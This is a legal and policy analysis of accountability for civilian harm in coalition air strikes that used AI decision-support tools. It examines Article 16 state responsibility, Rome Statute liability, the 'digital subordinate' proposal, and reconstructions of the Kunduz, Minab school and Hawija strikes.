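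Lawyers dispute whether the assisting state must also intend to help the wrongdoing. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the commentary adds that the relevant state organ must have intended to facilitate the wrongful conduct. Suppose nation A knows that a partner deliberately bombs clinics but keeps sending it building records, hoping the partner will use them only against real command posts. Nation A is responsible if knowledge is enough, but not if Article 16 requires that it act in order to help the attacks on clinics. Many lawyers take a middle position, under which a state counts as intending to facilitate a wrongful act if it knows its help will almost certainly serve that act. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the ICJ accepted Article 16 as customary law and treated knowledge as the minimum, without settling whether more was needed.

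How these rules apply depends on what a state supplies. Nation A shares thousands of building records and doesn't know that one of them describes a clinic, so it lacks the knowledge the rules require. Knowing that some old records are bound to be wrong is probably not enough, since a state providing aid does not normally assume the risk that others will use it unlawfully.

A model is similar at first. Nation C knows from its tests that the model makes mistakes, but it doesn't know which building it will misidentify next. However, if three reports in a month show that the model has mistaken clinics for command posts and that the headquarters strikes without checking, nation C would find it hard to claim ignorance if the same thing happens a fourth time.

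A target list is the riskiest thing to supply because it names particular places and has an obvious use. Boutin gives the example of a state that sends AI-generated targets for a partner to verify and approve. If the partner attacks them without adequate human approval, the supplier can become responsible once it learns of this, for instance from recurrent targeting mistakes. She suggests the same could apply to coalition members that knowingly let a partner keep using a biased system.

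A state's responsibility can depend on what it does after it learns of a problem, as New Zealand's experience in Afghanistan shows. Letts's *Intelligence sharing among coalition forces* uses Operation Burnham, a 2010 raid there by New Zealand special forces, as a case study. An official inquiry found that the intelligence behind the raid was largely accurate and that the force could reasonably rely on it. But it also found that New Zealand did too little about a real risk that Afghan authorities would torture a detainee, and did not respond properly when it learned that they might have done so. By the same reasoning, nation A might bear no responsibility for the first clinic but some for the second, if it had kept sending unchecked records in the meantime.

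Under Article 16, a nation that gives false information to a careful partner may face less legal risk than one that warns a careless partner. Nation A can be responsible for assisting nation B only if nation B committed a wrongful act. The more convincing the false record, the easier it is for nation B to show that it took every feasible precaution. If nation B broke no rule, nation A is not responsible under Article 16 for assisting it.

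Nation A's own duties may close this gap. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the court held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships of mines in its waters, without finding that Albania had laid them. If Nation A's agency knew that its record described a clinic and stayed silent, Nation A might likewise have breached its own obligations, particularly if it was a party to the conflict and had to take care to spare civilians. It is unsettled how far such a duty covers shared intelligence.

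The Geneva Conventions offer another basis for responsibility, since their common first article commits states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as forbidding states to assist others' violations and requiring them to do what they reasonably can to prevent such violations. Boutin adds that constructive knowledge, meaning what a state should have known, is enough under this article. Nation C might then have to check whether the headquarters was misusing its model, whereas under Article 16 it could wait until it found out. The United States rejects the broader duty to secure compliance by others, so coalition members may disagree about whether they owe it.

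An assisting state answers for its own contribution. If the headquarters would have struck the clinic anyway, nation A would not owe compensation for the strike itself.

### Which person committed a crime?

Criminal law concerns individuals. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers only natural persons, so the court cannot try a state, a company or an AI model. A person may be guilty of committing, ordering or assisting a crime, or, as a commander, of failing to prevent or punish one.

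It is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or against a hospital that is not a military objective. The officer who approved the clinic strike intended to destroy the building but believed it was a command post. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it negates the required mental element. The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable, so even a careless officer may be innocent of this crime if the belief was genuine. Bo notes that accidents with military AI fall outside the definitions of war crimes when the people involved lacked intent and knowledge.

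An unreasonable mistake is still harder to prove genuine than a reasonable one. If the officer opened an image that showed ambulances and a red crescent on the roof, judges could infer that he or she knew the building was a medical facility, whatever score the model gave it.

Correct output from an AI tool can also lead to a crime. Scharf and Bazzy describe an Israeli strike in Gaza in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. An AI tool analysed intercepted calls to estimate where he was. Commanders approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed him and more than 125 civilians. The possible crime in such a case is launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A prosecutor would ask what harm the commanders expected and what military advantage they anticipated, and it would be no defence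 that the software had located Biari accurately.

Cases in which the error rate is known are harder to decide. According to press reports that Scharf and Bazzy cite, Israel's Lavender system flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as possible militants, with an error rate of up to 10%, and analysts often spent only 20 seconds on each, mainly checking that the target was male. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources.

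If the reported figure is right, an officer who approves one target can be 90% sure that it is correct. A commander who approves the system for 50 strikes can be about 99.5% sure of at least one misidentification, since 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995 if the errors are independent. Article 30 of the Statute requires awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the ICC's appeals judges have interpreted as virtual certainty. The commander meets that standard for the campaign as a whole, but nobody meets it for any single strike. No court has settled whether such statistical knowledge is enough. If it were, almost any long air campaign might be criminal, because human targeting also produces predictable errors.

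An accessory who aids a crime under Article 25(3)(c) must act for the purpose of facilitating it. Under Article 25(3)(d), someone who contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose can be liable if they know the group intends to commit it. An engineer who updated the model for a headquarters that was honestly trying to hit command posts would meet neither requirement.

Under Article 28, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. No other part of the Statute punishes something like negligence. A coalition commander can't avoid this responsibility merely because nation B disciplines its own pilots, since the necessary measures may include reporting a crime to nation B. But the rule applies only if someone else committed a crime,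 and honest mistakes by the reviewer and the pilot are not crimes.

### The "digital subordinate"

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat decision support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to design and test the system properly, and the duty to prevent crimes would become a duty to monitor and override the system. Any discipline would fall on the humans responsible for the system. Developers, procurement officers and operators would also count as commanders, because each exercises authority over part of the system. A person who should have known that the system would produce unlawful attacks could then be guilty without having intended them.

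The idea has practical appeal. Commanders already have to seek information and may not rely blindly on a subordinate's assurances. A similar duty for software would remove the benefit of staying ignorant. Scharf and Bazzy also avoid strict liability, which would punish people who were not at fault. They think courts could adapt existing law, whereas a new treaty would be hard to negotiate.

But Article 28 requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and software can't commit one because it has no intent. If a human reviewer approved a clinic as a command post, knowing it was a clinic, Article 28 would already cover the commander. Treating software as a subordinate would make a difference only when no human committed the underlying crime, and Article 28 doesn't apply then. Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge in a footnote that the rule's focus on humans makes it difficult to apply to autonomous weapons.

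ICC judges could not easily supply the missing element themselves, because Article 22 requires them to construe the definition of a crime strictly, not extend it by analogy, and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. This is a serious problem for the proposal, whose main advantage is that it needs no new treaty.

Effective control is another obstacle. Nation C's procurement officer approved the model but couldn't stop the headquarters from using it on a particular night. The company's engineer is a civilian, and Article 28 applies a more lenient standard to civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Calling everyone a commander could also recreate the problem of many hands, because each could say that another had been responsible for training the "subordinate".

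To cover liability for assistance, Scharf and Bazzy propose a "digital co-perpetrator", so that people who knowingly contribute to a risky system could be accessories to its results. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped to supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him as an accessory without direct proof that he had carried out the crimes himself. But Katanga knowingly helped a group that intended to attack civilians. An honest targeting staff has no such intention, and the AI model it uses can't have one either.

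They also argue that knowingly taking a substantial risk of unlawful harm should satisfy the Statute. The ICC's virtual-certainty standard leaves little room for this, although the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. A safer route would be for a national legislature to create an offence, such as failing to test or supervise a targeting system when civilians die as a result. Military law already punishes some carelessness. After the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, prosecutors could charge Captain Wang with dereliction of duty without proving that he intended anyone to die.

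### Kunduz in the German courts

On the night of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters seized two fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, and the tankers got stuck on a sandbank. Colonel Georg Klein, the German officer who commanded the local base of the NATO-led force, feared that the Taliban would use the tankers against his troops. An informant repeatedly told Klein's staff by telephone that only insurgents were at the scene. The crews of two American F-15s offered to fly low over the crowd as a warning, but Klein declined and ordered them to bomb the tankers. Many of the people there were villagers collecting fuel. Nobody established the exact number of casualties, but estimates ran as high as 142.

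The strike didn't involve AI, but it had the same structure as the one on the clinic. An officer from one nation relied on a source he couldn't fully check and gave an order within a multinational command, and another nation's pilots carried it out.

German federal prosecutors closed their investigation of Klein in April 2010. They concluded that he had believed only insurgents were present and so lacked the intent and knowledge required for a war crime. Abdul Hanan, a villager who had lost two young sons, asked the German courts to order charges. They refused, and he complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the investigation had been inadequate.

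In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the Court found that Germany had a duty to investigate. Under the agreement covering the NATO-led force, Germany had kept exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its soldiers, so Afghanistan couldn't prosecute Klein. But the Court found that the investigation had met the required standard. Klein's belief was the decisive issue, and the authorities had secured the radio recordings and the aircraft's thermal images early on. Because Hanan's complaint concerned only the investigation, the Court did not decide whether the strike was lawful or whether it was attributable to Germany, NATO or the United States.

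Other relatives sued Germany for damages. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that German state-liability law did not cover military operations abroad and that international law gave individuals no claim of their own. It also held that Klein had breached no official duty, because he had used the sources available to him. The Federal Constitutional Court let the result stand in 2020, though it expressed doubts about excluding all such claims. Germany had already paid $5,000 for each of 91 people killed and 11 injured, without accepting legal liability.

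People in Berlin faced most of the consequences. The head of the armed forces lost his post and the former defence minister resigned from the government over the handling of information about the strike. Klein later became a general. Replacing the informant with a ranking model might have changed little for the first three of the four legal questions. Prosecutors would still have asked what Klein believed. A civil court would have had to decide whether relying on the model was reasonable, which would have required the model's test results as well as the radio recordings.

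### Other courts and the barriers to them

Suing someone else would probably not have helped the relatives. A state is generally immune from suit in another state's courts for the acts of its armed forces. Italy's courts allowed claims against Germany for Nazi war crimes, but the International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that this violated Germany's immunity, however serious the crimes. The clinic's victims therefore couldn't expect their own courts to hear a claim against nation A, B or C. The claimants in the Hawija strike case sued only the Dutch state, in a Dutch court.

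International organisations also have immunity. Relatives of people killed at Srebrenica sued the UN in the Netherlands. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity in 2012, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted this a year later, although the relatives had no other way to sue the UN. A 1951 treaty gives NATO similar immunity, which NATO can waive. An organisation can still choose to pay, as the UN did in 1965 when it agreed to compensate Belgian nationals for damage its forces had caused in the Congo.

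Suing the company may also fail. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because federal law bars damages for the military's combat activities and the court extended this protection to the suppliers.

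The families did receive compensation through diplomacy. Iran had sued the United States at the ICJ, and in 1996 the two governments settled. The United States paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability. This route requires the victims' government to pursue the claim and both states to consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction. It works badly against a state that only assisted, because under the *Monetary Gold* principle the ICJ can't decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of an absent state that hasn't consented. The ICJ would probably have to refuse a claim that nation A had assisted nation B's strike unless nation B joined the case.

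Human rights courts depend on jurisdiction in a different sense. A state owes duties under the European Convention only to people within its jurisdiction, and in 2001 the European Court held that people killed by NATO bombs in Belgrade were outside it. In 2025 the Court found that Russia's attacks in Ukraine fell within Russia's jurisdiction. A sustained invasion is very different from a single coalition air strike, so it is unclear how far the new reasoning extends.

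The table below applies the four questions to the clinic strike, assuming that the headquarters belonged to an alliance such as NATO and that nobody involved knew the building was a clinic.

| Question | Likely answer | Settled | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose act was it? | Nation B's, and possibly also the alliance's | Nation B answers for its pilot's official acts, even disobedient ones | Whether the alliance had effective control, and whether an honest, careful mistake is a breach |
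| Who helped? | Neither A nor C for the first strike, but possibly for later ones | Article 16 requires knowledge of the circumstances | Whether it also requires intent, and how far states must ensure that partners obey the law |
| Which person committed a crime? | Probably nobody under the Rome Statute | A genuine belief that the clinic was a command post rules out intent to attack a clinic | Whether knowledge of an error rate is ever enough, and whether courts could accept "digital subordinates" |
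| Where can the families go? | Nation B's courts first, then perhaps a human rights court | They can't normally sue foreign states at home, and the alliance is immune unless it waives its immunity | Whether nation B's law allows damages for combat abroad, and whether human rights treaties cover a single air strike |

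## Reconstructing a decision across agencies: the Minab school strike

Before a court or parliament can judge anyone for a strike, someone has to work out what happened. A real investigator starts with a ruined building and a list of the dead, and the people who know the rest may work for several agencies. This is harder than in the invented clinic case, where the facts are never in dispute.

The American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 is a difficult case. As of mid-October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and most of what the public knows about the decision comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

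### How to work back from harm

The work has five steps:

1. Fix the event. Establish the place, the time, the weapon, who fired it and who died. Where sources disagree, keep each figure with its source.
2. Freeze the records. Preserve the target file, the database entry, any warnings and the software version as they stood at the time of the strike.
3. Date every input. Give each one two dates, for the situation it describes and for the last time anybody handled it.
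4. List everyone who could have corrected a wrong input, whatever their job.
5. Ask which of them had to, and find the order or document that gave them the duty.

The second step is urgent because ordinary software repairs destroy evidence. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to its Maven software for re-checking the intelligence behind a target, according to a partisan newsletter's digest of a Bloomberg investigation (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). An investigator who opened Maven today would therefore not see what officers saw in February.

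The third step needs two dates because a person can review an entry, which makes it look current, without changing anything in it. The last two steps are separate because, in hindsight, many people could have helped, including some who had no duty to. Any parent in Minab, for example, could have told the US military that the building was a school but was not obliged to.

Each link in the trace also needs a label for the strength of its evidence. Here, a fact is established if anyone can check it against imagery or video, or if an official has stated it on the record. Anonymous reporting is weaker evidence, though it counts for more when several newsrooms have their own sources. Links without any of this evidence are inferences.

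Press reports can also produce the circular reporting that misleads intelligence analysts. In July, CNN reported, based on three sources, that commanders had bypassed warnings about old data. Other outlets repeated the story, and within days a letter from 25 senators mentioned it. The senators were citing the press, so their letter is not the official confirmation it appears to be.

### Fixing the event

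The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once belonged to the base. The strike came during lessons on the first morning of the American and Israeli war on Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). In a reconstruction published in July, AP (2026) reported only that "at least one" had hit it.

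The United States almost certainly carried out the strike. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base that day, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. Iranian officials displayed missile fragments, but in the March CNN report *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore could not confirm that these came from the school. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said that nobody had done it on purpose.

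The death toll is less certain. Early figures came from Iranian officials and state media, and the later counts are lower:

| Source of the count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, as The New York Times reported in March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in March | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, final count | 156 | 120 pupils, and an unborn child |
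| Independent investigators, as Shalev reported in September | 157 | 123 |
| Bloomberg's investigation, as Erfan relayed it in September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. It lists 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, although many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school. It also includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. The figures in the last three rows are close enough to put the toll at a little over 150, about four-fifths of them children.

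### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images show that the school building was walled off from the base between October 2013 and October 2016. In the earlier image, Amnesty International (2026) found a single walled compound with guard posts. In the later one, new walls separated two buildings from the rest, the guard posts near them were gone, and there were three new gated entrances. The New York Times found a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. An image from December 2025 shows people in front of the school. Nobody has established exactly when lessons began there.

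The official record was apparently never updated. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, passed the building to Central Command with a code that labelled it a military target. Officers at Central Command then used this outdated data to create the coordinates. CNN heard the same from two sources, and The Washington Post (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error, so this account is fairly well supported for anonymous reporting. In March, investigators still did not know how the old data had reached Central Command or whether DIA held anything newer.

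In 2019 an analyst recorded that the naval facility seemed to have become a school, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. The analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the authoritative target database. Staff reviewed the site several times in later years, but none of them updated the database.

The Decoder also cites The New York Times for the detail that the imagery was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the walls had been up for about three years, and Erfan describes a 2018 satellite image that already showed a football pitch and playground markings. If these dates are right, the usual explanation that the imagery was out of date may be incomplete, because even the old imagery should have raised doubts unless it was too coarse or nobody looked at it closely.

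The two dates for each input show where the age was hidden:

| Input | Situation it describes | Last known handling |
|---|---|---|
| Target entry | Apparently the base before the new walls, so 2016 or earlier | Several reviews after 2019, reportedly |
| Imagery | About 2019, reportedly | Not public |
| Analyst's note | The site in 2019 | 2019 |
| Strike list | Whatever the target entry described | Shortly before the war, reportedly |

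The strike list was the newest of these documents but was based on the oldest information. An officer who saw only the date of the list, or of the latest review, would have had little reason to worry that its information was out of date.

Yet the system apparently did give officers reason to doubt the intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages saying that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The targets went onto the strike list anyway. Later in July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reported that, according to two of the sources, commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Analysts had been unable to update everything in time, according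 to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

None of these accounts mentions a warning that the building was a school. If the accounts are accurate, the commanders knew that some targets on the list might be wrong but not which ones. They could have held back the targets with old data until someone had checked recent imagery. In their letter of 13 July (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), the senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

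The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting.

The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, before it used AI in targeting. American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA supplied erroneous data based partly on old maps. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times, and the CIA's director later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff was spread thin.

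### What is known about AI's part

Central Command used Maven during the campaign, and Maven incorporated Anthropic's model Claude. The public record does not establish what role, if any, either had in the strike on the school. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the company's software had been involved.

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame for the error. The officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused it and that a common human mistake was more likely. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor, reported much the same, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign.

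The account of the strike seemed to have changed by September, when officials involved in the unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg that its findings included an overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. The claim in Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike goes well beyond the findings the article describes.

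The March and September accounts can both be right because they concern different errors. In March, the question was whether software had mistaken a school for a military building. Nobody has produced evidence that it did, and the dates make it less likely, since the label seems to date from before the walls went up in 2016 and Maven's first models did not reach the field until late 2017. The September finding concerns people who trusted software to catch an error already in the data.

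Maven or Claude might also have moved the building up a list on the day of the strike, without having created the label. The Decoder refers to earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. No published account places the school among Claude's suggestions. Senator Tim Kaine's letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes the target lists for the initial strikes as "preselected". That might have left less for the software to choose, though people could have used software in the preselection too.

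*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that the debate should go beyond whether AI misidentified the school, because AI can also amplify existing failures. That reasonably describes what Bloomberg reported. But whether it happened at Minab depends on how the checks this target got with Maven compare with those it would have received at the old pace, and nobody outside the inquiry can make that comparison.

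The two main press accounts also conflict, and the conflict remains unresolved. CNN reported that the system warned that data was old and that commanders bypassed the warnings. Bloomberg reported that people expected Maven to detect the old data and that it failed to. The warnings CNN described may have come from a different system, or they may have been general alerts about many targets rather than the specific alert about Minab that people wanted from Maven. The difference matters for accountability because an officer who overrode a warning made a choice, while an officer who saw no warning may have been relying on a check that did not exist.

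Maven's records for the building would probably settle much of this. An investigator would want to know whether the software ranked the building, what date the screen showed for the intelligence, whether an alert appeared and, if so, who closed it.

### Who could have corrected the entry

At least three organisations handled the target or information about it. DIA kept the target data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplied satellite imagery, which intelligence officers are supposed to use to update a target when DIA's data is old. Central Command was responsible for checking the information both agencies sent, according to The New York Times.

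Applying the five-question test gives this provisional picture. Much of it is inference, because the Pentagon has named none of the people concerned:

| Post | Authority | Knowledge | Time and means | Record | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who wrote the note | Perhaps none over the target database | Yes, in 2019 | Enough to write the note | Yes, in the separate tool | Not known |
| Keeper of DIA's target entry | Yes | A fair chance, through repeated reviews | Years | Reviews, reportedly | Not known |
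| Central Command officers who made the coordinates | To check and query the data | A fair chance, if they asked for new imagery | Disputed | Probably | The military inquiry |
| Senior commanders who approved the list | Yes | Reportedly that data was old | Weeks of planning, then a rush | Warnings, reportedly | The military inquiry |
| Crew that launched the missile | Probably only to halt the launch | Probably only the coordinates | Little | Probably | The military inquiry |
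| Civilian-harm staff at Central Command | Probably only to advise | None, having never reviewed the site | One person left on the team | None for this site | Not known |

The launch crew is the clearest case of people who caused the harm without a fair chance to prevent it. The analyst had the right information but perhaps no power to change the entry. The senior commanders come closest to meeting all five conditions, because they had the authority to wait and, if CNN's sources are right, had been told why they should.

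The last row traces back to an earlier decision to cut Central Command's civilian-harm team. The team had shrunk from ten people to one, as The Intercept (2026) also reported, and Erfan attributes the cuts across the Pentagon to Hegseth's orders. A team of ten might have had weeks beforehand to examine the targets closest to civilian buildings, though it could not have examined every one of the more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Whether it would have identified the school is a guess, but whoever cut the team should have to explain who was meant to do its work.

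### Missing duties and neglected duties

A duty is missing when nobody was assigned a necessary task. The most likely example here is the handling of the analyst's note. The analyst may have done everything the job required by recording the change in the available tool. Someone else then had to transfer the note to the target database, but possibly no rule assigned that task to anyone. Kaine (2026) raised this issue in July, asking Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what procedures exist for reviewing the target afterwards.

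The gap between the two systems was not new. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. DIA oversees both MIDB and MARS, so its leaders could be made to explain the delay even if no individual had a duty to copy the note.

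Checking the data in Maven may have been a second duty that nobody held. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. Some staff at Central Command apparently thought the software would identify those deficiencies. If nobody had settled beforehand who would check the age of the data, each side could have believed that the other was doing it. Palantir's later additions to Maven suggest that an automated check was feasible, but not that the company had promised one in February.

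Verification at Central Command appears to be a duty that somebody had and neglected. Soon after the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) cited the attackers' legal duty to verify targets. The New York Times reports that Central Command's officers are responsible for checking what the intelligence agencies send them, although they sometimes don't in the opening days of a war. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, which might excuse an overworked officer more than the people who let the field wither.

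The repeated reviews after 2019 could belong under either heading. If reviewers had instructions to check new imagery and merely renewed the entry, they neglected a duty. If they only had to confirm that the naval base was still there, they may have done the reviews properly, and nobody had to check whether each building still belonged to the base. The written instructions for those reviews would show which case applies, but they are not public.

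The remedy depends on these distinctions, because punishing an officer would not fix a process in which no one had to pass on a note, and connecting two databases would not stop a commander from overriding a warning.

### Duty-holders whom no outside forum has heard

A third kind of failure occurs when investigators can identify the person who had the duty, but no forum has called that person to account. Whether this happened at Minab depends partly on which forum one means.

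Within a week of the strike, military staff had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which pointed to the United States. Cooper then ordered a "15-6", an administrative investigation that, according to Reuters (2026), usually takes sworn statements or interviews and can become a basis for discipline. A general from outside Central Command led it. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so at least some of the people listed in the table have had to answer questions.

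But in April the general's report went back to Central Command, whose strike it concerned. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* reported that by June officials were considering whether to classify the findings, which would have greatly restricted access to them. In July a US official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

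The usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July either. CNN's sources said Central Command never ordered it, which they called unprecedented for a strike of this importance. The US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it, but one source said both could have gone ahead at once. The third stage would have established the dates of the inputs and produced results that other agencies could have used, though it would not have determined fault.

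CNN's sources offered a political explanation. In 2025 DIA had done such an assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and its findings contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One source said senior leaders did not want a repeat. This is one side's account of other people's motives, but these events would give any DIA analyst a reason to be careful.

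Central Command also restricted the interview material to a handful of officers. This may have preserved the evidence, but it kept useful lessons from commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran. A command can freeze records to stop people from altering them and still tell those choosing the next targets that some entries are ten years out of date.

The 25 senators asked for the complete, unredacted investigation, an unclassified version fit for release, a plan to prevent a recurrence and a briefing, all by 20 July. Kaine's letter of 24 July set a deadline of 14 August. The Senate's annual defence bill would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he hands over the report, according to AP's story on WOKV. The penalty is modest, but it gives the demand some force that a letter lacks.

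The senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper, which was a sensible way to obtain a report, but neither man maintained the target's database entry. When CNN asked DIA about the strike in March, its spokesperson referred the question to the Pentagon. Investigators could therefore know well who ran the target database, even if those officials have never had to explain themselves outside the military.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran publicly found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Crust News reported that the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and found that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. According to Shalev, the mission had written to Washington three times and received no reply. The State Department said that it did not consider the report credible.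 The mission could not compel American officers to testify or punish them, and individual criminal liability would depend on what each person knew.

Bloomberg reported on 15 October, according to Crust News, that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Accounts published up to then mention no disciplinary action over the strike. Kaine had asked in July who else in the department had to review and approve the report, and an answer would have identified the people with the power to release it.

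## Reconstructing a decision across nations: the Hawija strike

Several American agencies hold records of the Minab strike, but one government owns them all and could order their release. After a coalition strike, the state that dropped the bombs may not own the records explaining why it did so. The Netherlands has been in this position since the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, when two of its F-16s bombed an Islamic State (ISIS) car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. Explosives inside blew up with far more force than the planners expected, and at least 70 civilians died.

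Nobody has reported any use of AI in the strike, which took place more than two years before Maven's first models reached the field. The case is relevant because Dutch officers approved the attack based on an American analysis they couldn't examine. An officer asked to approve a target proposed by an ally's AI system would be in much the same situation.

### How the factory became a target

The fullest account comes from the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), an independent Dutch inquiry usually called the Sorgdrager Commission after its chair. American analysts located the site in December 2014 and watched it until May 2015. A targeting cell at an air base in Virginia concluded from four reports that ISIS used it to build car bombs and store weapons. A Pentagon organisation that specialised in improvised bombs agreed, partly because vehicles could drive through the warehouses.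 The CIA confirmed the target from four human sources, but noted that a strike could cause collateral damage because of "the adjacent residential neighbourhood".

The surveillance lasted six months but was sparse. Between December and April, analysts had 13 image scans of the site and saw activity there only three times. They also reported about six detections of home-made explosives in April and May, each during a few minutes of observation. The material that went to the coalition's target board did not give the quantities.

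The coalition's limit for expected civilian deaths was zero. Planners first proposed five 500-pound bombs, which apparently gave a "high" rating for expected harm, so they switched to one 500-pound bomb and five 250-pound precision bombs. This reduced the nominal total from 2,500 to 1,750 pounds and the rating to "low". The estimate was one civilian death, the site's guard, in a daytime attack and none in a night attack. The planners still expected to damage neighbouring commercial buildings, some only 12 metres away.

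The calculation covered only the blast and fragments of the bombs themselves. The Dutch cabinet wrote in its reply to the commission that the coalition commander relied on his own experience to account for the explosives in the warehouses (Kabinet, 2025). Everyone involved knew that a bomb factory would contain explosives and might blow up, but nobody knew how much explosive was there. An officer reading a "low" rating might have wrongly assumed that it also covered the stored explosives.

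The Sorgdrager Commission concluded that the intelligence services had missed a large quantity of explosives, and that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk by attacking near housing with so little information. It also found that the American and Dutch militaries should have known that people lived as well as worked in the industrial zone, where displaced families were sheltering. The target board's papers listed only the warehouses to the east and west as a concern.

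### What the Dutch officers could check

Two Dutch red card holders, the officers who could refuse their country's part in a strike, worked at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar. They saw the proposed target and the result of the harm estimate, but not the underlying intelligence, which stayed within the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In an addendum to its report, the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2026) describes an email about another strike, in October 2014. A Dutch service member in Qatar wrote that he had to trust the American harm calculation because he was not allowed to see it.

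The red card holders remembered hearing that the site was in an industrial area, not a residential one, and that the risk to civilians was greater by day. The first meeting at which a Dutch officer could have asked about the surroundings took place on 28 May. Both red card holders and the Dutch liaison officer told the commission that somebody else had attended it. The planners finished their weapons proposal on 30 May, after that meeting and the target board had both forwarded the target.

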